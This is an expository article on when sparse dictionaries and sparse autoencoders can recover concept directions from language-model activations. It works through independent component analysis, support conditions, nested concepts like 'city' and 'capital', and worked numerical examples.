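# Correlated and nested concepts in sparse dictionaries: which directions the data determine

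## Sparse dictionaries and the assumption of independent sources

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers for every token, called the activation. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers who want to know what a model represents look for directions in the space of activations instead. A sparse dictionary is a collection of directions chosen so that a sum of a few of them comes close to any given activation. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as cities, rivers, or text in French.

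Whether the hope is reasonable depends on how much one can learn about hidden causes from a signal that mixes them. Signal processing has a clear answer when the causes are statistically independent. But concepts in text are not independent. Any text that mentions a capital also mentions a city, and mentions of rivers appear near mentions of bridges more often than they would by chance.

### The linear model

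The usual starting point is a linear model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

x = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here x is the activation, a vector with d entries. Each source zᵢ measures how strongly one concept is present in the input, and is zero if the concept is absent and positive otherwise. Each column aᵢ of the matrix A is an atom, the direction that belongs to that source. A sentence about a flood in Prague might have nonzero sources for "city", "capital", "river" and "disaster", with many thousands of others at zero. The set of active (nonzero) sources is the support of the input, and the value of an active source is its magnitude.

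Nobody observes z or A, so Peng and colleagues rightly treat the linear model as a postulate and test its consequences. The model could be wrong for some concepts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) includes an example of a network that represents a count along a curve, which a dictionary of straight directions can only split into pieces. Below, we assume the linear model holds and ask what the data would then determine.

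### Why covariance is not enough

A model is identifiable if the distribution of what we observe fixes its parameters. The linear model never strictly meets this definition. Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that one can always double an atom and halve its source, or list the atoms in a different order, without changing the activations. If sources may take negative values, one can also flip the signs of an atom and its source together. These ambiguities do no harm, since an atom's length and place in the list don't affect its direction. Here, "identifiable" therefore means fixed by the data and the stated assumptions, up to order, sign and scale.

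The harmful ambiguity is rotation, and two dimensions are enough to see it. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and let the two atoms be the horizontal and vertical unit vectors of the plane. A scatter plot of x is a round cloud. Now turn both atoms by 45 degrees and define new sources

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new atoms and sources reconstruct every x exactly. Each new source has variance 1, and the covariance between them is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the rotated pair meets every assumption the original pair did. The same is true for any other angle, so even infinitely many samples of x would not determine which axes generated them.

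The ambiguity comes partly from the Gaussian distribution and partly from using covariance as a summary. If each source is instead a fair coin taking the values +1 and −1, the activations sit on the four corners of a square. The turned sources still have variance 1 and covariance 0, but they are no longer independent, because whenever z₁′ equals √2, both coins show +1 and z₂′ must be 0. If they were independent, the average of z₁′² times z₂′² would be 1 × 1 = 1. It is 1 in the Gaussian case and 0 in the coin case. Covariance does not detect this difference because it involves only products of two factors, and the difference appears in products of four.

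The same holds in any number of dimensions. Younes (2025) shows in *Introduction to Machine Learning* that after a linear change of coordinates gives the data unit variance in every direction, only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) remains to be found. Covariance carries no information about that rotation. Principal component analysis uses only covariance, so it chooses directions by convention, making them perpendicular to each other even when the true atoms are not.

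### Comon's theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, replaced zero covariance by full independence as the criterion. The identifiability theorem that goes with this method rests on earlier results by Darmois and Skitovich from the 1950s:

> Let x = Az, where A is square and invertible, the sources are mutually independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. Then any other decomposition of x into independent sources has the same atoms, up to order, sign and scale.

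Suppose that x = Az = A′z′ are two decompositions into independent sources. Then z′ = Cz, with C = (A′)⁻¹A. Darmois and Skitovich proved in effect that if two components of Cz include the same source, they are dependent unless that source is Gaussian. So if the sources are non-Gaussian, each component of z′ can contain only one component of z, and C only reorders and rescales the sources. If two sources are Gaussian, C can also rotate those two into each other and leave the rest unchanged.

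Younes points out that the new sources need only be independent in pairs, because pairwise independence already forces C into this form. An analyst can therefore consider only pairs, and a single dependent pair puts a model outside the theorem.

The assumption that sources are independent has a mixed record in fields that have used independent component analysis for decades. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, note that for some data no linear transformation yields independent components. Their example is finance, where the volatility of many assets rises and falls together. An algorithm for independent components will still return an answer on such data, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the answer is correct.

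### More atoms than dimensions

Comon's theorem also requires A to be square, and this condition fails for language models. Peng and colleagues study embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with d = 3072 and d = 4096. People write about more than a few thousand concepts, so a dictionary that covers them needs more atoms than dimensions. Such a dictionary is called overcomplete, and its matrix has no inverse. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, show that the familiar "at most one Gaussian" condition holds only when there are no more sources than observed dimensions. They give an exact criterion for the overcomplete case, but it still assumes that the sources are independent.

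When the dictionary is overcomplete, knowing A is also not enough to determine z from an activation. For example, if the atoms a₁ and a₂ are the standard unit vectors of the plane and a₃ is the unit vector along the diagonal between them, the activation (1, 1) equals both a₁ + a₂ and √2 a₃. Sparsity is the standard way to choose between such explanations. One assumes that only a few sources are active on any input and looks for the explanation with the fewest atoms.

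Such an explanation is unique under a known condition on the dictionary's spark, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) restates the condition: if the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different explanations with at most m atoms each. This is because subtracting one explanation from the other would give a combination of at most 2m atoms that sums to zero. In the plane with three atoms, the spark is 3, so uniqueness holds for m = 1 and fails for m = 2, which is why (1, 1) has both a one-atom and a two-atom explanation.

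The discussion so far assumes that the atoms are known. Learning them from data requires variety as well as sparsity, because an analyst can isolate an atom that appears in many different combinations as what those combinations share. Classical results on dictionary learning therefore replace full independence with the requirements that few sources are active at once and that the supports vary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires, among other things, that no two atoms always occur together (the next section gives the exact test on supports) and that the magnitudes within a support vary freely enough to fill out a region. Neither condition requires independence, so two strongly correlated concepts can still satisfy both.

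### How a sparse autoencoder works

In practice the tool for learning such a dictionary from a language model is the sparse autoencoder, a neural network with one hidden layer that takes an activation in and tries to give the same activation back. Its hidden units are called latents, and their number is the width of the dictionary. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, slightly simplified, it consists of two steps:

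u = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Du + b

The first step, the encoder, computes the strength of each latent. Each row of the matrix E is the encoder direction of one latent. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with that direction, adds an offset from c, and applies a function σ that sets most results to zero. A common choice for σ is the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step, the decoder, computes the reconstruction x̂. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, and x̂ is the sum of the decoder directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength in u, plus a constant vector b. When people say that a sparse autoencoder has found a direction for "city", they usually mean a column of D. The columns of D are the candidates for the atoms, and u is the candidate for z.

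Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the latents' magnitudes, which pushes training towards solutions with little total activity. Halving every u and doubling every column of D would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, follows common practice and requires every decoder direction to have length 1.

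A TopK autoencoder replaces the L1 penalty with a hard limit. It keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0, the number of active latents. L0 and L1 are different measures of sparsity and can rank the same two dictionaries differently. Designers often add an auxiliary loss to stop latents from becoming permanently inactive. Nelson and colleagues train dictionaries of 4,096 latents with k = 40 on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Peng and colleagues use up to 131,072 latents.

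The loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, and a dictionary that does well on both may or may not contain the atoms. Extra width does not guarantee that it will, since it only supplies what *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls "candidate directions".

Training can also miss atoms that the data do determine. Nelson and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with supports chosen about as evenly as possible, and trained the same autoencoder several times from different random starts. They then matched the decoder directions between each pair of runs and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. With an ordinary TopK autoencoder the average was 0.606, an angle of more than 50 degrees. This was partly due to a mismatch specific to the test, in which sources could be negative but TopK latents could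 not. On the same data, allowing negative latents raised the average to 0.935, and adding a more powerful encoder and a term that keeps co-active atoms distinct raised it to 0.999.

It is easier to make the reverse error of treating agreement between training runs as proof that the data determine a direction. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability for an autoencoder as agreement between independent runs, because one can measure that without knowing the true atoms, and they call it a prerequisite for finding them. It is only a prerequisite, because if the data leave a direction open and the loss favours one choice, every run will make that choice and the result will look stable even though the loss determined it.

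### Kinds of dependence

Since sources are zero most of the time, it helps to separate whether a source is active (its support) from how strongly it is active (its magnitude). Two sources can depend on each other through their supports, their magnitudes, or both. If sources i and j are active with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and their activity is independent, both are active with probability pᵢpⱼ. Every kind of dependence in the table departs from this product except the last, which concerns magnitude.

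| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive correlation | both active more often than pᵢpⱼ | "river" and "bridge" |
| Negative correlation | both active less often than pᵢpⱼ | "river" and "desert" |
| Nesting | the child is active only when the parent is | "capital" (child) and "city" (parent) |
| Exact co-occurrence | each is active whenever the other is | "capital" and "seat of government", in a corpus without exceptions |
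| Mutual exclusion | never both active | "dog" and "bird", said of one animal |
| Linked magnitudes | when both are active, the strength of one is informative about the strength of the other | "golden retriever" and "dog" |

Nesting is an extreme case of positive correlation, and mutual exclusion is an extreme case of negative correlation. Exact co-occurrence is nesting in both directions, and a few exceptions are enough to break it. For example, Amsterdam is the Dutch capital but the government sits in The Hague, so "capital" and "seat of government" will occasionally occur separately in a corpus that includes a little Dutch news.

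Linked magnitudes are the least visible kind of dependence because they can leave both the supports and the covariance unchanged. In the standard case, described by Mesters and Zwiernik, two independent sources with mean 0 and variance 1 are multiplied by the same random factor τ. Their covariance remains zero, but if τ is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the average product of their squares is 41, whereas independence would require 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso apply a version of this to nested concepts. They multiply the child's magnitude by the parent's and divide by the parent's average, so that a weak "dog" comes with a weak "golden retriever".

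That formula comes from SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that generates artificial activations from known atoms. Its standard setting has 16,384 sources in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 sit in 128 trees of nested concepts, where siblings are mutually exclusive and magnitudes are linked, and the whole set has a weak random correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right amounts for a real language model. Some evidence suggests that nesting is common. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs among the latents of their largest dictionary for Google's gemini-embedding-2, in chains such as "Food", "Potatoes", "Hash browns". Latents are not sources, and training may have created some of these pairs or hidden others, though it probably didn't create obvious ones such as "Food" and "Potatoes".

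### City, capital and river

A small example will serve from here on. It has three sources, with atoms that point in three linearly independent directions:

- "city" is active on 25% of tokens;
- "capital" is active on 5% of tokens, and only when "city" is;
- "river" is active on 5% of tokens, independently of the other two.

The percentages are far higher than in real text, to keep the arithmetic readable. Every capital is a city, so "city" and "capital" are active together with probability 0.05, four times the 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 expected if they were independent. The correlation between the two on-off variables is about 0.40. "City" and "river" are active together with probability 0.0125, exactly the product of their separate probabilities.

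Three sources could in principle form eight supports. Here only six occur:

| Active sources | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.7125 |
| "river" | 0.0375 |
| "city" | 0.1900 |
| "city", "river" | 0.0100 |
| "city", "capital" | 0.0475 |
| "city", "capital", "river" | 0.0025 |

The two missing supports are "capital" alone and "capital" with "river". If the concepts were independent and had the same three frequencies, these supports would account for 3.75% of tokens. They actually account for none, however large the sample.

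Comon's theorem therefore does not cover this model, so it does not guarantee that the atoms for "city" and "capital" can be recovered. They may still be recoverable, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and Mesters and Zwiernik prove identifiability under several weaker ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations will return a direction for each of its latents whether or not the atoms are recoverable. One known outcome is absorption, in which the latent for "capital" includes the "city" direction and the latent for "city" does not activate on capitals.

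## What the pattern of co-occurrence determines

Whether the data can determine a concept's direction depends first on which other concepts occur with it. To check this, we can list all the supports that contain the concept and keep only the concepts that appear in every one. If only the concept itself remains, the supports are enough to distinguish it from all the others.

Four of the six supports in the running example contain "city": "city" alone, "city" with "river", "city" with "capital", and all three together. Their intersection is {city}, so "city" passes. "River" also passes, since it sometimes occurs alone. "Capital" occurs in only two supports, one with "city" and one with "city" and "river". Both contain "city", so their intersection is {city, capital} and "capital" fails.

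A second concept stays in the intersection only if it is active whenever the first one is. A concept therefore fails exactly when it is the child of another concept or when the two always occur together. Weaker correlation does not change the outcome. "River" would still pass if 99% of its tokens also mentioned a bridge, although seeing the exceptions would take more data.

### The singleton intersection property

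Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, call this the singleton intersection property: a collection of supports has it if every concept passes. To see why it matters, it helps to start with an earlier proof by Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*

Suppose many inputs share one support S with k sources, and the sources' magnitudes vary enough that any k of these inputs are linearly independent. Suppose also that a different dictionary reproduces the same inputs with at most k atoms each. This dictionary has finitely many k-element sets of atoms, so if there are enough inputs, at least k of them must use the same set S′. Those k inputs span the subspace belonging to S, and they also lie in the subspace belonging to S′. Neither subspace has more than k dimensions,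 so the two are equal.

This argument matches subspaces, and intersecting them then gives directions. In the running example, inputs with "city" and "river" lie in one plane and inputs with "city" and "capital" lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of "city". Another three-atom dictionary for the same inputs must span each plane with two of its atoms. Any two different pairs out of three share one atom, which lies in both planes and therefore on the line. Larger dictionaries need a longer counting argument, which makes up most of Garfinkle and Hillar's proof.

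Without noise, and for a rival dictionary with the correct number of atoms m, their theorem is:

> Let the data include a family of supports with the singleton intersection property, each with k sources, such that every source is in the same number of supports. Suppose the atoms of any two of these supports, taken together, are linearly independent, and that each support occurs with more than (k − 1) · C(m, k) lists of magnitudes, any k of which are linearly independent. Then every dictionary of m atoms that reproduces the data with at most k active atoms per input has the same atoms, up to order and scale.

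C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of m. With noise, the error in the atoms grows at most in proportion to the reconstruction error, if the reconstruction error is small enough.

The condition on supports is much weaker than it used to be. Hillar and Sommer required every possible set of k sources to occur. In an example from Garfinkle and Hillar, the sources form a square grid and the supports are just its rows and columns. With 4,096 sources and k = 64, that makes 128 supports, out of more than 10¹⁴¹ possible sets of that size. Every source passes the test because it is the only one in both its row and its column.

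The condition on the atoms is also weaker than the usual one. The spark condition requires every combination of 2k atoms to be linearly independent, including combinations that never arise. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires independence only for pairs of supports that do arise. In one of their examples, six atoms lie in a five-dimensional space, and the sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. Those four atoms are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for k = 2. But if the only supports are neighbouring pairs around a ring of six, no two supports together contain all four atoms, and the theorem still applies. The weaker condition is helpful for language models, since most combinations of concepts never appear in any text.

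The number of magnitudes is the least realistic requirement. For m = 4,096 and k = 64, it exceeds the size of any conceivable corpus. This number comes from applying the counting argument to the worst case. Garfinkle and Hillar report that a small fraction of it was nearly always enough in simulations with small families of supports.

Still, some such requirement is necessary. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) constructs nine inputs that two different dictionaries explain equally well. Each dictionary has three atoms in three dimensions, two atoms are active on each input, and sources may be negative. In a flat cross-section of the space, the plane spanned by two atoms appears as a line, and an input appears as a point. Each dictionary therefore gives three lines, and the inputs are placed at the nine points where the first dictionary's lines cross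 the second's, so every input is on a line of each dictionary. Each line has three inputs, but the theorem requires more than (2 − 1) · C(3, 2) = 3. A fourth input on one of the first dictionary's lines removes the ambiguity, because any three other lines cross that line in at most three points. Cohen and Gillis consider this arrangement unlikely to arise by chance, because randomly chosen magnitudes produce it with probability zero.

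The theorem also covers a rival dictionary that is too wide, but the guarantee is weaker. In the grid example, each surplus atom lowers the number of true atoms the dictionary must contain by one, so a dictionary with 4,196 atoms must contain at least 3,996 true ones. If each source is in 64 supports instead of two, 65 surplus atoms reduce that number to one. This limitation matters because nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents.

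These conditions are sufficient, but Garfinkle and Hillar leave open which of them are necessary. The running example doesn't quite fit them because its supports have different sizes. This hardly matters for "city" and "river", since each is sometimes the only active source, and the activations then point along its atom. "City" is alone on 19% of tokens and "river" on another 3.75%. "Capital" fails the test, but that alone does not prove that its direction is undetermined. Proving it requires an explicit alternative, which is given in the section on nesting below.

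### Sufficient richness

Nelson and colleagues use a stricter condition in their theorem about sparse autoencoders, which they call "sufficient richness". For every latent i, there must be two supports that share only i. For every two latents i and j, there must also be two supports that share no latents, one containing i and the other containing j.

The singleton property requires only that all the supports containing concept i, taken together, have nothing but i in common, whereas the first part of sufficient richness requires two supports that share only i. Suppose the supports are all sets of three out of four concepts. Concept 1 is in {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}, whose intersection is {1}, but any two of these share two concepts, so sufficient richness fails. Requiring sufficient richness keeps the proof short. Nelson and colleagues take two supports that share only i, find the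 matching supports in a second autoencoder, and show that these also share exactly one latent, whose direction must be close to that of i.

"Capital" fails both parts, because "city" is in every support that contains it. However, the assumption is about the latents of a trained autoencoder, whose supports may differ from those of the underlying sources. In a dictionary with absorption, for example, the supports are:

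- none
- "river"
- "city, not capital"
- "city, not capital" with "river"
- "capital city"
- "capital city" with "river"

Every latent now sometimes occurs alone, and the list meets both parts of the condition. So by merging two of the true sources, a dictionary can satisfy sufficient richness even when the sources themselves do not. Two training runs that both absorb "city" into "capital" could then learn matching latents without finding the original atoms.

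### What nesting costs

Let the parent "city" have atom a_p and strength z_p, and let the child "capital" have atom a_c and strength z_c. For any number λ,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

The right-hand side adds λz_c a_p in the first term and takes it away in the second. It describes the same activation with a different child direction, a_c − λa_p, and a different parent strength, z_p + λz_c. The parent's direction and the child's strength stay as they were. (If decoder directions must have length 1, the child's strength also changes by a constant factor.)

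The identity holds for any two sources. When they are nested, the parent is already active whenever the child is, so for λ ≥ 0 the new description never needs more active sources than the old one. If "capital" could occur without "city", then z_p would be 0 and z_c positive on some input, and the new description would need two active sources instead of one.

Suppose the two atoms are perpendicular, with a_p = (1, 0) and a_c = (0, 1). On tokens about Paris, Vienna and Lyon, "city" has strengths 2, 1 and 2, and "capital" has strengths 1, 1 and 0. The activations are then (2, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

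| λ | Child's direction | Strength of "city" on Paris | on Vienna | on Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | (2, 1) | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Every row reproduces all three activations exactly. For example, with λ = 1, the Paris token is 3 · (1, 0) + 1 · (−1, 1) = (2, 1). Lyon's coefficients are the same in every row because the child is not active there.

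For λ ≥ 0, both concepts are active on exactly the same tokens as before. Peng and colleagues emphasise that the directions and strengths are not unique under nesting, but that each concept is active on the same tokens in all the alternatives. The plane that contains the two atoms is also the same in every row. The data do not determine where in that plane the child's direction lies, because one can add or subtract any permitted multiple of the parent's direction.

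Strengths cannot be negative, which limits how far λ can fall below zero. The parent's new strength, z_p + λz_c, must be at least zero on every token, so λ cannot be less than −r, where r is the smallest ratio z_p/z_c on any token where the child is active. In the table, the smallest ratio is 1, on the Vienna token, which rules out the last row. At λ = −1, the parent's strength is already zero on Vienna but still positive on Paris, so its activation pattern has changed.

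If parent and child have equal magnitudes on every capital, the parent's activation reaches zero on all capitals at λ = −1, and the child's direction becomes a_c + a_p. This is full absorption, which reproduces the data exactly with one active latent per capital instead of the two in the true description. Values of λ between −1 and 0 give partial absorption, in which "city" is active on capitals but too weakly.

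The permitted range of λ therefore depends on an assumption about magnitudes. If the child can be arbitrarily strong relative to the parent, the smallest ratio is zero and only λ ≥ 0 remains. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent and restrict λ in this way. They contrast this with earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, who studied the same identity as a possible source of absorption without that restriction. The two positions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about magnitudes. Which assumption is closer to the truth for a given pair of concepts in a given language model has to be tested empirically. A general concept such as "city" could well be weak in a sentence that is mainly about a government, which would favour the restriction, but a model might also represent both concepts at a standard strength.

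Even with the restriction, the child's direction can vary widely. With perpendicular atoms, it can turn almost 90 degrees away from the parent's as λ grows, approaching the exact opposite of "city". With equal magnitudes, it can also turn up to 45 degrees towards "city", for a total range of 135 degrees. The cosine similarity between "capital" and "city" can therefore be anything from just above −1 to 0.71. If an analyst finds that the two decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, that describes the dictionary, and the analyst cannot infer the angle between the atoms from the supports alone.

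The ambiguity grows in longer chains. In Peng and colleagues' chain of "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns", the intersection for "Hash browns" contains all three concepts if the nesting is exact. One can then subtract separate multiples of "Food" and "Potatoes" from the direction of "Hash browns" and adjust the strengths of those two concepts to compensate, so the direction of "Hash browns" is fixed only within a three-dimensional subspace. The direction of "Food" remains fully determined, so the most general concept in a chain is the safest to interpret.

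Exceptions to the nesting make the directions identifiable in principle. Some texts describe Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein, as a town, and "city" might be inactive there. Suppose this happens for 1% of capital tokens, or 0.05% of all tokens. A dictionary with λ = 1 can still reconstruct them, as (0, 1) = 1 · (1, 0) + 1 · (−1, 1), but it has to activate "city" on a text about a town. That raises the average number of active latents by 0.0005, compared with 0.35 in total. With unlimited data, this penalty is enough to single out λ = 0 among these dictionaries if the criterion is the number of active latents. In actual training, many other imperfections would have larger effects. Peng and colleagues build a margin into their basic assumption for this or a similar reason. They assume that whenever one concept is active, every other concept is absent with at least some fixed probability.

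### Concepts that always occur together

If "capital" and "seat of government" always occur together in a corpus, each is in the other's intersection, so both fail the test. The nested identity then applies in both directions, and the data determine neither atom's direction.

Suppose again that the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and consider the alternative directions (2, −1) and (−1, 1). An input with strengths 2 and 1 has the activation (2, 1), which equals 3 · (2, −1) + 4 · (−1, 1). In general, strengths x and y become x + y and x + 2y, which are positive whenever x and y are. Both new sources are therefore active on exactly the same inputs as the old ones. Yet neither new direction is close to either atom. The first is about 27 degrees from its nearest atom (cosine similarity 0.89), and the second is 45 degrees from its nearest atom (0.71).

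If the strengths of the two concepts vary separately, the data determine at least the plane their atoms span. If the strengths are always equal, every activation lies along the sum of the two atoms, so the data don't determine even the plane, and an analyst would see a single concept. Peng and colleagues state that nobody can disentangle two sources that always co-occur, and they exclude this case from their theorems. In practice, an analyst can add texts where one concept occurs without the other, if such texts exist.

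### Varied supports with fixed magnitudes

So far the failures have come from supports that are too uniform. In other examples, every concept passes the test but the data still don't determine the directions, because the magnitudes vary too little.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, study concepts whose strengths, when active, are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. They prove that a number of samples polynomial in the problem size determines the atoms if every three concepts occur together in a non-negligible share of the samples and the dictionary approximately preserves the lengths of sparse combinations. They also show that it isn't enough for every pair of concepts to occur together.

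Four atoms are sufficient for an example of this kind. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ be perpendicular unit vectors, and define

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/2

b₂ = (a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)/2

b₃ = (a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)/2

b₄ = (a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄)/2

These are perpendicular unit vectors too. Now let exactly two sources be active on each input, with every pair equally likely. There are six pairs and four choices of sign, so there are 24 possible inputs. Each of them is also a combination of exactly two of the b's with strengths ±1. For example,

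a₁ + a₂ = b₁ + b₂ and a₁ − a₂ = b₃ + b₄

a₁ + a₃ = b₁ + b₃ and a₁ − a₃ = b₂ + b₄

The 24 inputs are equally likely under both dictionaries, so no amount of data can distinguish them, even though the supports include every possible pair of concepts. Concept 1, for example, is in {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, whose intersection is {1}. The supports also meet Nelson and colleagues' stricter condition.

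Inputs with three active sources distinguish the two dictionaries. Writing a₁ + a₂ + a₃ in terms of the b's takes four atoms, with strengths 3/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, while the first dictionary needs only three, each with strength 1. The proof by Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan relies on a similar observation. They check a candidate direction by taking its dot product with every sample. For a true atom the results are close to 0 or ±1, and for most other directions they are not. The exceptions have dot products of about ±1/2 with two of the atoms, as each b does here. On a sample with three sources, b₁ gives ±1/2 or ±3/2 and so fails the check.

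This condition requires concepts to occur together, whereas the singleton property requires them to occur apart. The difference arises because random signs supply the information that nesting removes. The running example satisfies the requirement on triples, since "city", "capital" and "river" occur together on 0.25% of tokens. If "city" and "capital" have independent signs, the nested identity turns the strength of "city" into ±(1 + λ) on some capitals and ±(1 − λ) on others. These are all ±1 only if λ = 0, so an analyst who knows that strengths are ±1 can exclude every other value. This is one example of what independent magnitudes can add, but the usual sparse autoencoder cannot use it in this form because its latents have no negative strengths.

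### One colour and one shape

With non-negative sources there is a simpler example, and it resembles how many properties behave. Suppose every input shows one object with exactly one colour and exactly one shape, each at strength 1. The activation for a red square is the sum of the atoms for "red" and "square". Choose any vector v, add it to every colour and subtract it from every shape:

(red + v) + (square − v) = red + square

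The same cancellation occurs for every combination, since each input has one colour and one shape. All activations, supports and strengths remain the same.

In an example with two colours and two shapes, "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" are the four coordinate directions. If v is half of "square" plus half of "circle", the new "red" is (1, 0, ½, ½) and the new "square" is (0, 0, ½, −½). The direction for "red" now includes the average of the two shape directions, and "circle" is now the negative of "square". The new "red" and the new "square" still add up to (1, 0, 1, 0), the same as before the change.

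Since v is arbitrary, the new direction for "red" can be any vector. Nesting leaves less freedom, because the child's direction stays in a known plane. The data still determine the difference between two colours or between two shapes, because v cancels when one subtracts the new "blue" from the new "red". They do not determine the direction for "red" on its own. The constant vector b in a sparse autoencoder adds to the freedom, because one can add one vector to all colours and a different one to all shapes, then subtract both from b.

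Every colour and every shape passes the singleton test. "Red" is in {red, square} and {red, circle}, which share only "red". Grammar has similar cases, such as verbs that always have one tense and one person. Inputs that break the pattern, such as a patch of red with no shape, would help because they would show the atom for "red" by itself.

Neither example contradicts Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, which also requires many different magnitudes. With four atoms and supports of size two, it needs more than C(4, 2) = 6 pairs of strengths on each support, no two proportional. The example with signs has only two such pairs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), because the other two are their negatives, and the example with colours and shapes has one. A single input spans a line, however often it is repeated, so it cannot identify the plane that its two atoms span. Changing the overall brightness does not help,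 because (2, 2) is proportional to (1, 1).

Nelson and colleagues assume that the magnitudes on each support fill out a region. They originally assumed only that each support comes with one sufficiently diverse batch of k inputs, but found that this was too weak when they formalised their proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Inputs that share a support in one autoencoder may be split among several supports in another, and the proof needs a diverse batch within one of these smaller groups. The corrected assumption ensures that some of the groups remain diverse.

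For colours and shapes, even a little separate variation exposes the shift. If the colour has strength α and the shape has strength β, then

α(red + v) + β(square − v) = α red + β square + (α − β)v

The last term vanishes only if α = β. One object with a vivid colour and a vague outline would rule out a given v, provided the model represents the two properties at different strengths.

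## When magnitudes help, and when only a subspace is determined

Varied strengths are enough to determine the directions for colours and shapes but not for nested concepts, where the identity with λ holds whatever the strengths are. To single out one value of λ, we have to assume something about how the two strengths are related.

### Looking only at capitals

Comon's theorem does not apply to the running example as a whole because "capital" is never active without "city". It can still apply to part of the data. Suppose we keep only the 5% of tokens where "capital" is active. "City" is active on all of them, so only the strengths of the two concepts vary. If those strengths are independent on these tokens, and "river" is independent of both as before, the theorem implies that the data determine all three directions.

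The strengths always meet the condition on Gaussian sources, because a Gaussian variable is sometimes negative and a strength never is. But a strength that varies symmetrically around a value far above zero can be nearly Gaussian, and the analyst would then need a lot of data to recover the directions. The theorem also doesn't identify which recovered direction belongs to the parent, but the analyst can tell from tokens about ordinary cities.

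Suppose we leave out "river", the atoms are perpendicular, and each strength is 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the other. The activations on capitals are then (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the atoms. Under the alternative with λ = 1, the parent's strength on the four tokens becomes 2, 3, 3 and 4. It is 4 only when the child's strength is 2, so the strengths are no longer independent. Their correlation for general λ is λ/√(1 + λ²), which is 0.71 at λ = 1 and zero only at λ = 0.

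This calculation used nothing but a correlation, although covariance was useless against rotations earlier. The difference is that tokens about ordinary cities already fix the parent's direction. Once one axis is known, requiring zero correlation fixes the other, and non-Gaussian strengths are not needed. The result is a simple recipe. The child's strength is the same in every alternative, up to scale, so one can measure it without knowing λ. (In the plane of the example, it is the dot product with any vector perpendicular to "city".) Then regress the activations of capital tokens on that strength. The slope is

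a_c + [Cov(z_p, z_c) / Var(z_c)] a_p

where the covariance and variance are taken over capital tokens only. If the two strengths are uncorrelated there, the slope is the child's atom.

Separating two concepts that always occur together requires the full theorem, because no token contains one without the other. "Capital" and "seat of government" were such a pair in the corpus without exceptions. Infinitely many pairs of directions give them uncorrelated strengths, but if the true strengths are independent and non-Gaussian, only the true pair gives independent strengths. So the claim that two such concepts cannot be separated holds only if nothing is known about their magnitudes.

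This information disappears when strengths are constant. If "city" and "capital" both have strength 1 on every capital, the four corners collapse into one point, a_p + a_c. We can find a_p from tokens about ordinary cities, but subtracting it from this point gives a_c only if "city" is exactly as strong on Paris as on Lyon. If its strength on capitals were 0.5, a_c would be the same point minus 0.5 a_p, and a single point is not enough to tell which strength is right.

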